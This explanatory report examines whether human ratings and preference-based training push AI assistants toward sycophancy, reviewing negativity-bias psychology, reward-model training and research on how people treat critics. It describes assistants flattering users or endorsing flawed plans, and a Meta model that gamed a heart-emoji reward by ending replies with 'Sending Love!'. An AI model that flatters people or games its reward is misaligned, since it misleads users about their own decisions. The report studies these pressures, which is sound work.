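# Why users punish disagreeable AI assistants more than they reward honest ones

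## The claim, its terms, and how users' ratings reach a model

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, is a conversational system built on a large language model, a program that learns to write replies from very large amounts of text. Companies shape their assistants' behaviour partly with human ratings. People compare or score replies, and training then makes the assistant more likely to write the kinds of replies they rated highly. An old worry is that this method favours flattery. A more specific version is that people lower an assistant's rating more for contradicting or criticising them than they raise it for being right. If so, training on ratings would push assistants to agree with people who are wrong.

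Suppose a user wants to start a company that delivers meal boxes. She pastes her business plan into two assistants, asks each for an opinion, and then rates their replies. In the plan, a box sells for $30, but food, packing and delivery cost $34. Nothing in the plan would lower that cost, and she is counting on growth to make the company profitable. One assistant calls the plan thorough and exciting and proposes a launch date. The other replies that the company will lose $4 on every box, that more customers will increase the loss, and that she needs a higher price or cheaper delivery before she does anything else.

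### What a low rating might be for

If she marks the second assistant down, several features of its reply could explain why. It disagrees with her, meaning that it tells her, in whatever tone, that a belief, a plan or a reading of a situation is mistaken. It also criticises her, meaning that it judges her work negatively. Disagreement and criticism often occur together, but an assistant that corrects her on the date of a war disagrees without criticising anything she made.

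A reply is rude if its tone shows disrespect ("anyone with a calculator could see this"), and an assistant can be rude while agreeing with every word she wrote. A cold reply is milder and only lacks friendly or caring language, as when it consists of the two cost figures and a minus sign. Refusal is separate from both, and an assistant that declines to look at the plan has not told her she is wrong about anything.

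The data tend to blur these distinctions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model at Meta to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji from users. The model sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, since users seldom react warmly to being refused. Counting those scores as punishment for disagreement would overstate how much users punish it. In experiments, tone is similarly hard to separate from disagreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed one assistant to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and participants still rated it less respectful than the default assistant. However, the instructions had changed the assistant's manner as well as its opinions, and Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell which of the two participants were marking down.

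The first assistant's reply is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating the user where the evidence does not warrant it. Sycophancy often occurs with friendliness, but the two are different. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire study, splits sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic scored about 2.2 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones on uncritical agreement, but only about half a standard deviation higher on excitement. At least for those chatbots, an enthusiastic tone was a much weaker sign of sycophancy than uncritical agreement.

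Accuracy and honesty also differ. An assistant is accurate if what it says is true, and honest, as this report uses the word, if it says what the evidence supports even when the user would rather hear something else. The first assistant could have been accurate but dishonest by praising only what deserved praise, such as the size of the market, and leaving out the $4. If the $34 in the plan was a typing error for $24, the second assistant could have been wrong but still honest. It is hard for a user to reward either quality when she rates a reply, because she sees at once that it disagrees with her but may not learn whether it is right until the money runs out months later.

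### The neutral point

Suppose a user rates a flattering reply 6 out of 7 and a critical one 4. We can't tell from these ratings alone whether she rewarded the flattery or punished the criticism, because that depends on how she would have rated an ordinary reply. The whole gap is a reward for flattery if she would have given an ordinary reply a 4, and a punishment for criticism if she would have given it a 6.

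To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs a neutral assistant for comparison, one that neither affirms nor challenges the user. It might, for instance, lay out the plan's assumptions without judging them. The penalty for disagreement is how far ratings fall below the neutral assistant's, and the bonus for agreement is how far they rise above it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic replies as better and more trustworthy than non-sycophantic ones, which could reflect either a penalty or a bonus. Studies with a third assistant can help separate the two, but their results differ. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for an agreeing one and 4.56 for an opposing one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more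 effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of 500 people preferred a sycophantic assistant to both a neutral and a challenging one.

A neutral assistant is harder to find than it sounds. The default assistant that Naveed and Fain used as their baseline sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of two-choice questions, while an assistant indifferent to the user's opinion would match it about half the time. Compared with a neutral baseline, one that already favors agreement makes the reward for agreeing look smaller and the penalty for disagreeing look larger.

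The claim also needs a third quantity, the credit people give for being right. A correct disagreement should score roughly the neutral rating, minus the penalty for disagreeing, plus the credit for accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neutral reply gets 5, disagreement subtracts 1.5 and being right adds 0.5. The honest verdict on the meal boxes then gets a 4. If the credit were 1.7, it would get 5.2, more than the neutral reply. A flattering reply could still score higher, because a half-point bonus for agreement would bring it to 5.5, unless the user noticed that the praise was unfounded and took something off.

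### From a rating to a trained model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal replies, written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes higher-rated replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Some of those signals concern correctness or safety, and others concern whether people like the reply. "Preference-based training" means training on the second kind.

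People cannot read and score every practice reply, so developers usually train a substitute for them, a reward model. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Raters see two replies to the same message and choose one, or they score a single reply.
2. The reward model, itself usually a language model adapted to output a number, learns to predict those verdicts. For choices between two replies, it learns to give the preferred reply the higher score.
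3. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant toward whatever scores well.

An assistant can learn to praise business plans without anyone writing a rule that tells it to. If raters choose the praise over the reply that mentions the $4 in enough conversations like the one about the meal boxes, the reward model can learn that preference, and the assistant can learn it from the reward model.

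*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop over 15 versions of Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. The last reward model with reported figures agreed with the annotators' choice in 74.6% of pairs from recorded conversations and 65.0% of pairs from live ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the assistant learns from an imperfect prediction of what raters prefer, and it can exploit the errors in that prediction. When Han and colleagues trained a Meta assistant to score well on their heart-emoji model, hearts from real users rose by up to 28%, but optimizing too strongly for that score produced a model that kept closing with "Bye! Sending Love!"

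Pairwise comparisons and absolute ratings carry different information. A pairwise comparison records only which of two replies the rater preferred. It doesn't show whether she liked the praise in one or resented the criticism in the other. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that comparisons determine the learned scores only up to a constant. Adding ten to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the data have no neutral point. An absolute rating judges one reply alone, with a number or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and could in principle have a neutral point. In practice, the middle of the scale tends to be the absence of a rating. About 0.1% of the messages in the data that Han and colleagues used had received a heart, and they labelled every other message zero, so a user who was offended and a user who just closed the window are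 counted the same way.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. Paid raters follow guidelines and often judge conversations they took no part in. A hired annotator who reads the exchange about the meal boxes has no savings in the company and may find the warning helpful, but the user who wrote the plan may not. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. They did not test this.

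Developers draw on both groups. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and adds that the company may train on chats that users report with the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out, but does not mention ratings. None of these documents states how much weight ratings carry relative to other signals.

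User ratings can influence an assistant without entering its training. Before a release, OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small group of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so ratings help determine which model everyone else gets.

### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the case that ratings make assistants too agreeable runs like this.

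1. People weigh negative information about others more heavily than equally strong positive information. Psychologists call this negativity bias. The premise would be false if good and bad acts of matched strength moved people's judgments equally. It could also be true of only part of what people judge. They assess one another mainly on warmth (good intentions) and competence (ability), and a bias in judging the first need not carry over to the second.

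2. Disagreement registers as negative information about the assistant. The user has to take the remark about the $4 as a sign of something wrong with the assistant, and not only with her plan. How much an act tells an observer about the character or ability behind it is its diagnosticity. The premise fails if people treat disagreement as undiagnostic, or as a sign of competence, or if they object only to the rudeness or coldness that sometimes comes with it.

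3. Accuracy earns less than disagreement costs. This would be false if people rated correct disagreement, delivered in the same tone as a neutral reply, at or above the neutral point.

4. These judgments enter the data used in training. They might not, if developers filtered them out or relied on raters who do not share users' reactions. Nie and colleagues offer a partial counterexample. They found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and for this and other reasons they did not let predicted thumbs-ups steer reinforcement learning directly. They did use them to help select training examples.

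5. Training turns the judgments into behaviour. This fails where other reward signals outweigh them. OpenAI believes that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check until an April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o, which added a signal from users' thumbs among other changes, weakened it. The premise also fails where the learned reward favours correction in the first place. Shapira and colleagues found that publicly available reward models preferred agreement with a user's mistake on roughly 30–40% of test prompts, and where the models preferred correction, selecting the highest-scoring replies made sycophancy rarer.

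The conclusion is that training presses assistants toward agreeableness. "Presses" means only that the pressure exists, and a stronger one could outweigh it.

The conclusion doesn't depend equally on every premise. Negativity bias and the reading of disagreement as a bad sign explain why people would punish an assistant for contradicting them, but the pressure would be just as real if they did so for some other reason. Even the third premise is stronger than the conclusion requires. A reward model trained on comparisons responds to the gap between the flattering reply and the honest one, and a bonus for flattery widens that gap as well as a penalty for honesty does. Whether people are penalizing honesty or rewarding flattery matters more for the remedy. If they are punishing a cold or disrespectful tone, an assistant could deliver the same bad news more kindly and lose little in the ratings,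 but if they are giving extra credit for praise, kinder wording would close only part of the gap.

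## Negativity bias in judgments of people

The evidence for negativity bias, the first premise, comes from experiments on how people form impressions of one another, most of them done decades before chatbots existed. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people lists of words describing someone, typically changed one feature of the list between groups, and compared their impressions. Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, trace the research that found negativity bias back to this study, although Asch did not study the bias himself.

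Kanouse and Hanson proposed an early version of the idea in 1972 that was narrower than the later slogan "bad is stronger than good". In their version, the bad parts of a thing get extra weight only when they can't be separated from the good parts, as when a rancid taste ruins a soup. They suggested that this happens because good things are more common than bad ones. People come to expect good things, so a bad thing differs more from what they expect than an equally good thing does. If someone expects behaviour worth +1 on some scale, an act worth +2 exceeds that expectation by one point, while an act worth −2 falls short of it by three.

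### Four components

Rozin and Royzman divide the bias into four components. One, negative potency, means that a bad event has a stronger psychological effect than a good event of the same objective size. They illustrate it with the endowment effect. When experimenters give an object to randomly chosen people, the new owners often want about twice as much money to give it up as other people would pay to get it.

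A steeper negative gradient means bad things gain force faster than good things as they get closer. In a 1948 experiment, rats in an alley pulled toward food and away from an electric shock, and the pull away from the shock increased more sharply as they got closer. Rozin and Royzman also report a study in which people rated a good event and a bad event due on the same day. They rated the combination as worse when that day was tomorrow than when it was a month away.

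Negativity dominance occurs when people judge a combination of good and bad things to be worse than the sum of the parts' subjective values. Suppose that losing $100 feels exactly as bad to someone as winning $150 feels good. If she would still rather have neither than both, the loss dominates. Similarly, a cockroach that touches a meal ruins it, but no food is so delicious that its touch would make a plate of cockroaches appetising.

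Greater negative differentiation means that people draw finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones. For instance, they have a larger and more varied vocabulary for unpleasant qualities than for pleasant ones.

Dominance probably matters most for ratings of an assistant, because users usually give the whole reply a single score. The honest reply to the meal-box plan might have a clear layout, a useful cost comparison and a polite opening, but also say that the company will lose $4 on every box. Potency is how much that news would hurt on its own, and dominance is how much it lowers the rating of the rest of the reply. If the gradient also applies to chatbots, the news should hurt more the week before the launch than a year before.

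### The broad case

In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) looked beyond impressions of people to money, health, learning and close relationships, and concluded that the rule in their title had hardly any exceptions. They favour an evolutionary explanation, which is that an animal may die if it overlooks a danger even once, whereas overlooking an opportunity may only mean missing out on something good.

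Several studies of negativity bias are about judging strangers. In a 1961 study of job interviews, interviewers who leaned toward hiring a candidate needed 3.8 unfavourable pieces of information to change their minds, while those who leaned toward rejection needed 8.8 favourable ones. Berry and colleagues filmed people talking about their lives and showed the tapes to others. The more negative emotion words a speaker used, the less likable and competent viewers found them. Positive emotion words made no significant difference to either judgment.

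Interviewers have a reason to be cautious apart from how they weigh traits. As Baumeister and colleagues point out, hiring a bad employee may do more harm than turning away a good one. A user who rates a chatbot's reply risks very little either way, so we shouldn't expect user ratings to show the same ratio as the interview figures.

The way Baumeister and colleagues gathered studies also limits what their review can establish. They began with about 100 replies to a request on a psychologists' mailing list instead of running a systematic search, and they cared more about agreement across fields than about the strength of the evidence within each one. A collection like this can show that an asymmetry turns up in many places, but not how often researchers looked for one and found nothing.

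One of the reviewers later defended the conclusion in the British Psychological Society interview *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*. The reviewer said they had all searched hard for exceptions and found no case in which good is stronger "if all else is equal" (a condition that is hard to meet).

### What counts as equally strong

To compare how much good and bad acts count, researchers first have to find a good act that is as good as the bad one is bad. A famous study compared lottery winners with people paralysed in accidents, and found that the accidents affected happiness for longer than the wins did. Baumeister and colleagues concede that nobody can say whether winning a lottery is as good as paralysis is bad.

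Money makes it easy to match a loss with a gain of the same size, but Rozin and Royzman acknowledge that in their own unpublished data, plain wins and losses of money did not reliably show that losses weigh more. Personal traits and acts have no such unit, so researchers usually ask a separate group of people to rate how favourable each one is, then choose pairs that are equally far from neutral. Some studies match other qualities as well. Ito and colleagues (1998), in *Negative information weighs more heavily on the brain*, recorded electrical brain activity while people looked at pictures, and found a larger response to negative pictures than to positive ones even though the two sets were equally probable, extreme and arousing. This is good evidence for an asymmetry early in processing, but brain responses to pictures are very different from judgments of character.

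The philosopher Jennifer Corns (2018) argues in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* that the terms of the general claim "bad is stronger than good" are too vague to test, and that specific hypotheses should replace it. "Bad feelings are stronger than good feelings" and "bad inputs have stronger effects than good inputs" are separate claims. For example, a user might feel awful about her business plan for a week and still give the assistant a fair score, or she might feel little and give it one star.

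The meal-box plan shows how hard it can be to match positive and negative statements. "You will earn $4 on every box" and "you will lose $4 on every box" involve the same amount of money, but the user already expects to make money, so only the loss surprises her, and she learns more from it.

### Averaging an impression

Norman Anderson, a psychologist who studied how people combine information, supplied a simple model in which the difference in weight becomes a number. Each trait has a value, s, for how favourable it is, and a weight, w, for how much it counts. The overall impression is the weighted average:

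impression = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a person has three traits rated +2 each and one rated −2. If all four count equally, the overall impression is (2 + 2 + 2 − 2) / 4, or 1.0. If the negative trait counts double, it adds −4 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator, and the impression falls to 2 / 5, or 0.4. The negative trait is still rated −2, but it has a larger share of the total weight. It would have to count triple to cancel the three good traits.

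In 1965, Anderson tested whether people judge others by averaging their traits, using good and bad traits equally far from neutral. People with both good and bad traits were judged less favorably than a simple average predicted. Hodges found in 1974 that averaging predicted judgments of trait pairs only when both traits were positive. In every other pair, the more negative trait counted for more, even when both were negative.

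The model also explains why a researcher can miss the extra weight. If all of someone's traits are worth −2, their average is −2 whether each counts once or ten times, because the weights cancel. Rozin and Royzman cite work by Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis from 2000 that found no negativity bias when people compared someone with only good attributes to someone with only bad ones, as simple averaging predicts. Rozin and Royzman similarly classify the bias in impressions as dominance, which appears when good and bad are together, and not as potency.

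Anderson, however, did find that people with only bad traits were rated further from the midpoint than people with only good ones. A fuller version of the model can explain both results by including the impression people hold before they learn anything. Suppose that starting impression is 0 and has a weight of 1. Four traits at +2 then give a rating of 1.6, and four at −2 with double weight give about −1.8, so the bad person is rated slightly further from the midpoint. But if people start with a mildly favourable impression of +1, the ratings become 1.8 and about −1.7. Judging by the ratings alone, good traits would then seem slightly stronger, even though bad traits still count double.

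### Why a bad act can reveal more

Fiske (1980), in *Attention and weight in person perception*, found that people gave more weight to negative or extreme behaviour when judging how likable someone was, and looked at it for longer. In a preliminary study and the main one, 126 students rated the likability of 16 people shown on slides. In the main study, they saw two photographs of each person's behaviour, one showing sociability and the other civic activism. The preliminary ratings had placed these behaviours on a scale from bad to good. Fiske used Anderson's model to estimate the weights from the students' ratings, and recorded how long they looked at each slide by having them work the slide changer themselves. She interpreted the results to mean that people attend to what is informative.

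Reeder and Brewer proposed in 1979 that people judge how informative, or diagnostic, an act is by their assumptions about which acts each kind of person can produce. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how Reeder and colleagues tested the proposal. Participants thought that a very dishonest person would readily try to act honestly for a reward, but that a very honest person would be less willing to act dishonestly for one. The pattern reversed for ability, as participants believed that a very intelligent person could pass for an unintelligent one, but not that an unintelligent person could pass for a brilliant one.

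People may treat a lie as stronger evidence of someone's character than a truthful remark, since liars tell the truth most of the time too. When judging ability, they may give more weight to a brilliant solution than to a silly mistake, since clever people make silly mistakes too. Skowronski and Carlston found this pattern in 1987. Dishonest acts changed people's predictions of someone's future behavior more than honest acts did, but intelligent acts changed them more than stupid ones did. The researchers developed the idea into a general theory of impressions in 1989, and in 1992 they reported that people still saw someone as intelligent after one very intelligent act and three stupid ones. Good moral impressions were much more fragile, because new immoral acts easily overturned them, while new moral acts did not easily repair bad ones.

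Giving more weight to rude remarks than to kind ones need not be a mistake. Suppose that unfriendly people are rude in 40% of encounters and friendly people in 5%, and that both are kind in the rest. By the rules of probability, a rude remark should multiply an observer's odds that the speaker is unfriendly by eight (40/5). A kind remark should multiply the odds that the speaker is friendly by only about 1.6 (95/60). The table repeats this calculation for questions, also with invented figures.

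| What the observer sees | Chance if the person is friendly or able | Chance if not | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rude remark | 5% | 40% | 8 times, toward unfriendly |
| A kind remark | 95% | 60% | 1.6 times, toward friendly |
| A hard question, answered correctly | 60% | 5% | 12 times, toward able |
| A hard question, answered wrongly | 40% | 95% | 2.4 times, toward not able |
| An easy question, answered correctly | 99% | 80% | 1.2 times, toward able |
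| An easy question, answered wrongly | 1% | 20% | 20 times, toward not able |

On these figures, it takes five kind remarks to outweigh one rude one. The asymmetry looks even larger if the observer starts with a good opinion. Someone who is 90% sure that a new colleague is friendly should be about 53% sure after one rude remark and about 93% sure after one kind remark.

The last two rows show that whether success is more informative than failure depends on difficulty. A correct answer to a hard question is impressive because few people could give it. When nearly everyone can answer, a correct answer is very weak evidence of ability, and a wrong answer is more informative. So the common summary, that bad acts reveal more about morality and good acts reveal more about ability, is true of outstanding performances but not of routine ones.

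A rude remark and a kind remark might be equally far from neutral in favourability but differ in diagnosticity, or how much they reveal about the person. Giving the rude remark more weight would then look like a bias if judged by favourability alone, but like sound inference if judged by diagnosticity.

Baumeister and colleagues think diagnosticity explains only part of the extra weight people give to bad traits, and they cite a 1992 experiment by Martijn and colleagues. Participants judged people who were either incorruptible or corrupt and either clever or stupid. Every combination except the one with two good traits left a worse overall impression than simple averaging predicted. Stupidity therefore lowered the overall impression, even though it is supposed to be less informative about ability than cleverness. The results seem to differ because Skowronski and Carlston asked in 1987 what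 someone would do next, while Martijn and colleagues asked what participants thought of the person overall. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply is closer to an overall verdict, so the special value of success in judgments of ability may not protect an assistant's ratings.

### Warmth, morality and competence

How much the asymmetry affects an overall judgment depends on the trait being judged. The terms "warmth" and "competence" come from Fiske, Cuddy, Glick and Xu, and warmth includes both friendliness and trustworthiness. *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* (Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund, 2017) summarises earlier research as showing that warmth generally counts for more than competence in the overall impression.

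Later work divided warmth into morality, which includes honesty and fairness, and sociability, which includes friendliness. A con artist, for example, may be very friendly but dishonest. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* (2022) cites studies in which moral traits influence overall impressions more than either competence or warmth does, and in which people learning about someone look for information about morality first.

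When the assistant disagrees, the user might take its remark about the $4 as unfriendly, honest, or both. If moral qualities affect her judgment more than friendliness does, honesty should improve her opinion of the assistant more than unfriendliness harms it. But she may not see the remark as a moral act, and people give limited credit for honesty they already expect.

People also judge experts differently from acquaintances. Stasiuk, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, asked 413 participants in three experiments for their impressions of a financial adviser, a car mechanic or a physician. Impressions depended mainly on whether the expert solved the client's problem. Participants negatively judged experts who made a mistake and left the problem unsolved, whether the experts' intentions were moral or immoral. Someone who asks an assistant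 about the economics of meal boxes is using it more like a financial adviser than a new neighbour, so findings about warmth may not carry over unchanged.

### Where the asymmetry shrinks or reverses

Most of the classic experiments used extreme behaviour, and the effect seems to depend on it. Rusconi and colleagues describe a study by Wojciszke and colleagues in which participants read about a man who returned extra change to a shop, or who caused an accident and ran away. Negative acts had more influence than positive ones. The difference disappeared when the acts were milder, such as admitting to an examiner that he did not know an answer or pushing to the front of a queue.

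In their own studies, Rusconi and colleagues found the opposite assumption for moderate traits. Participants thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly, and a small meta-analysis of the results found the same asymmetry for competence. An observer who assumes this should learn more from a fair act than from an unfair one. For example, if fair people act unfairly 30% of the time and unfair people act fairly 20% of the time, an unfair act multiplies the odds that someone is unfair by about 2.7, while a fair act multiplies the odds that they are fair by 3.5. A courteous correction of someone's business plan, if it is a bad act at all, is surely closer to a moderate one such as queue-jumping than to an extreme one such as fleeing an accident.

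Jørgensen and colleagues tried to reproduce the classic asymmetries in a more lifelike setting. They asked 72 Swedish students to imagine that they had moved to a new neighbourhood. The students learned about ten acts by each of eight neighbours, one act at a time, and rated the neighbour's warmth from 0 to 100 after each act. Between the first act, which was always neutral, and the last, ratings rose by about 19 points for mainly warm neighbours and fell by about 22 for mainly cold ones. The three-point gap is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small enough to be chance. In a second experiment with 96 students, ratings of competence rose by about 18 points for competent neighbours and fell by about 20 for incompetent ones, so the expected advantage for good performances did not appear. A third experiment combined the two dimensions and reproduced neither asymmetry.

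The students in the first experiment also estimated how likely each neighbour was to do various warm and cold things in future. They rated warm neighbours 35 points more likely to act warmly than coldly, and cold neighbours only 11 points more likely to act coldly than warmly. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that warm acts influenced these estimates more. But across all eight neighbours, the students rated warm acts about 12 points more likely than cold ones, so a general expectation of decent behaviour could explain the whole difference. Only a neutral neighbour, with no known warm or cold acts, could have shown what the students expected by default. Without that baseline, the estimates are as hard to interpret as a comparison between a flattering reply and a critical one.

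This mild positivity is common. *Is good more alike than bad?* (2022), a study of invented political profiles, notes that people typically approach strangers and neutral objects positively. Rozin and Royzman discuss a related proposal by John Cacioppo and colleagues that weak good and bad signals together produce a slightly favourable response, and that bad signals outweigh good ones only as both grow stronger. Rozin and Royzman also accept that memory tends to favour the positive, especially after long delays. A user's general opinion of an assistant after a month may therefore be more favourable than the scores she gave at the time.

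A different objection accepts that bad information often has more effect but denies that its badness is the reason. Unkelbach, Alves and Koch (2020), in *Negativity bias, positivity bias, and valence asymmetries*, attribute the effect to the environment, where good things are common and similar to one another, while bad things are rarer and more varied, so a bad one stands out. *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* (2026), which sets out this account formally alongside the evolutionary one, gives two reasons why good things are alike. Many qualities are good only within a narrow range and bad on either side of it, as temperature is for a living body. Something good also has to be right in every respect, so one fault is enough to spoil it. Praise for a business plan tends to sound like other praise, but a plan can fail because of its costs, its market, its suppliers or the law.

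The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when good things are rare, which evaluative conditioning experiments can test. In these experiments, people repeatedly see something neutral together with something pleasant or unpleasant, and come to like or dislike the neutral thing accordingly. Rozin and Royzman had cited early experiments of this kind as evidence that bad is stronger. Sperlich and Unkelbach, in *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, reanalysed pooled data from many such experiments and found no negativity bias. They suspected this was because the experiments use equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant things, unlike ordinary life. In preregistered studies with 785 participants, they varied how common each kind was. According to In-Mind, an online psychology magazine, the results show that rare things have a stronger effect, whether they are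 positive or negative.

This is the most serious challenge to the first premise as a law of psychology, but it doesn't undermine the premise's use in the argument about assistants. If good behaviour is more common, people will still react more strongly to bad behaviour, but because it is rarer, which could change. Conditioning also involves simpler judgments than judging a person's character, so the result may not settle how to interpret the older findings about character.

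Bad impressions can outlast good ones even when people weigh good and bad information equally. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, points out that people choose whom to see again. Later meetings can correct a good impression that came from luck, but if a first meeting goes badly by chance, there may be no later meetings to correct the bad one. The user who closes the second assistant in annoyance and goes back to the first may never find out that the second was right about the $4, and by the time her money runs out, she may not remember which assistant warned her.

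### What the theory predicts for a polite assistant

People expect a commercial assistant to be polite, so politeness should barely improve their opinion of it. If, say, a well-designed assistant is polite in 99% of its replies and a badly designed one in 90%, a polite reply raises the odds that the design is good by a factor of only 1.1, while a rude reply raises the odds that it is bad by a factor of ten. On any version of the theory, rudeness should lower people's opinion of an assistant far more than courtesy raises it.

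Disagreement is less clear evidence, because its effect depends on how often the user expects good and poor assistants to disagree. One user may believe that a good assistant would find fault with 30% of business plans and a poor one with 40%. Criticism then lowers her odds that the assistant is good by a factor of only about 1.3. Another user has only ever used assistants that praise everything, and thinks that a good one would find fault with 2% of plans and a poor one with 20%. The same criticism lowers her odds by a factor of ten. A third might believe that good assistants find fault more often than poor ones, in which case criticism should raise her opinion of the assistant.

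Accuracy on easy questions is like politeness. Users expect it, so a right answer should raise their opinion of the assistant only a little, and a blunder should lower it a lot. A correct but unwelcome answer to a hard question should earn much more credit, since few assistants could have reached it, but only if the user learns that it was correct.

A prediction follows from the experiments on rarity that does not follow from the evolutionary account. People accustomed to an assistant that usually takes their side, like the default one in Naveed and Fain's study, will find disagreement unusual. If they react strongly because it is unusual, they should penalize each disagreement less when an assistant disagrees more often, and value its praise more. If they instead react to disagreement as a threat, however common it is, the penalty should persist long after they have got used to hearing it.

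## How people treat critics and bearers of unwelcome news

The second premise is that users take disagreement as a bad sign about the assistant. Research on human critics points to three reactions that could carry over to AI assistants. People suspect those who disagree with them of bias, dislike whoever brings them bad news, and drift away from colleagues who rate them lower than they rate themselves. But other experiments have found that people want criticism more than their critics expect.

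### Suspecting bias

People generally assume they see the world as it is, an assumption psychologists call naive realism. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) explains how this assumption makes disagreement look like bias. Someone who thinks the facts alone led him to support a welfare bill will expect any objective person to support it too. If a colleague opposes it, he first wonders whether she lacks information. If she has heard the same facts, he concludes that ideology or self-interest has distorted her view.

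*When disagreement gets ugly* (Kennedy and Pronin, 2008) tested this idea in a series of studies, which Psychology in Action describes in *Biased About Biases*. In the first set, participants judged a university president who had explained her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. Kennedy and Pronin also varied how extreme her position was, but this made no significant difference to how biased she seemed.

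Kennedy and Pronin then asked people how they would deal with a US senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. A psychological profile described the senator as either prone to bias or fairly objective. Nearly all participants preferred cooperative responses, such as listening attentively, to competitive ones, such as attacking the senator's credibility, but the preference was weaker when the senator seemed biased. In another study, participants saw a competitive opponent as more biased than a cooperative one, so a disagreement can escalate as each side's reaction strengthens the other's suspicion of bias.

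The study of the president measured disagreement rather than creating it, so some participants may have disagreed with her because they already thought she was biased. Politics may also encourage suspicion more than most subjects do. However, *I AM Being Fair* found a similar pattern in personal conflicts, where people thought their own view was fair and the other person's was biased. Pronin also cites research on bargaining in which buyers and sellers each blamed price disagreements on the other's greed.

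The previous section left open how often a user thinks a good assistant would criticise a plan like hers, and naive realism suggests an answer. If she thinks her meal-box plan is obviously sound, she will expect a good assistant to agree and will take criticism as strong evidence of a bad one. She may not suspect bias, though, since the assistant has nothing obvious to gain by discouraging her. She could instead decide that it doesn't understand her market, which is the earlier step in Pronin's account. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* links naive realism to people's tendency to attribute less knowledge to those who disagree with them. If she reacts this way, disagreement would lower her opinion of the assistant's competence more than her opinion of its intentions, although people have also judged chatbots biased for disagreeing with them.

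### Disliking the messenger

Earlier research had found that people often think badly of those who give them negative feedback. The British Psychological Society points out that they may have good reason to, because a reviewer can be unfair. John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, removed that reason by studying messengers who had no control over the news they delivered. In one of their eleven experiments, a messenger told participants the result of a random drawing. Those who got bad news found the messenger relatively unlikeable.

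Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News*, a blog account of the experiments, attributes the dislike to people's desire to make sense of what has happened to them. Recipients did not dislike bystanders who were present when the news arrived. Messengers who apologised or expressed empathy still received poor ratings. In two experiments, John and colleagues varied what recipients knew about the messenger's motives, and recipients disliked the messenger less when they knew those motives were benevolent.

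An assistant that tells a user she would lose $4 per box is partly a messenger, since it gets that number by subtracting one figure in her own plan from another. If these results apply to assistants, "I'm sorry to say this" would do little for its rating. Making clear that it wants her company to survive might do more, though she may not believe that a program wants anything.

The random drawing also involved no disagreement, because the participants had no opinion for the messenger to contradict. Some of the apparent penalty for disagreement may therefore be a penalty for bad news. A researcher could separate the two by including users who are too pessimistic. If a user wrongly fears that her boxes lose money, an assistant that corrects her is disagreeing with her but giving her good news, so bad news can't be the reason if she still gives it a low rating.

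### Avoiding critical colleagues

People can also respond to criticism by distancing themselves from the critic. In *Shopping for Confirmation*, Green, Gino and Staats (2016) followed about 250 employees of a food-processing company in the western United States. Each December from 2012 to 2014, employees evaluated themselves and their peers, and each January they listed the colleagues in their network. Employees were more likely to drop a colleague the following year if that colleague had rated them lower than they rated themselves. When they had to keep working with the critic, they looked for new contacts with few ties to their usual group. Those who did this performed worse over the next year.

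A relationship that was already failing could have caused both the harsh review and the break, so Green and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 305 students to write a short story and rate its creativity from 1 to 10. Each student then received a partner's review that scored the story two points higher or two points lower than the student had. Of the students given the higher score, 70.1% wanted the partner's advice in a later trivia task, compared with 56.2% of those given the lower score. Students found the lower score more threatening, and this threat statistically explained the difference in their choices.

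A second experiment compared the harsh score with a more neutral one, equal to the student's own. The result was similar, so flattery alone can't explain it. Green and colleagues also found that people who first had a chance to affirm their own worth did not experience the harsh score as threatening and kept the relationship.

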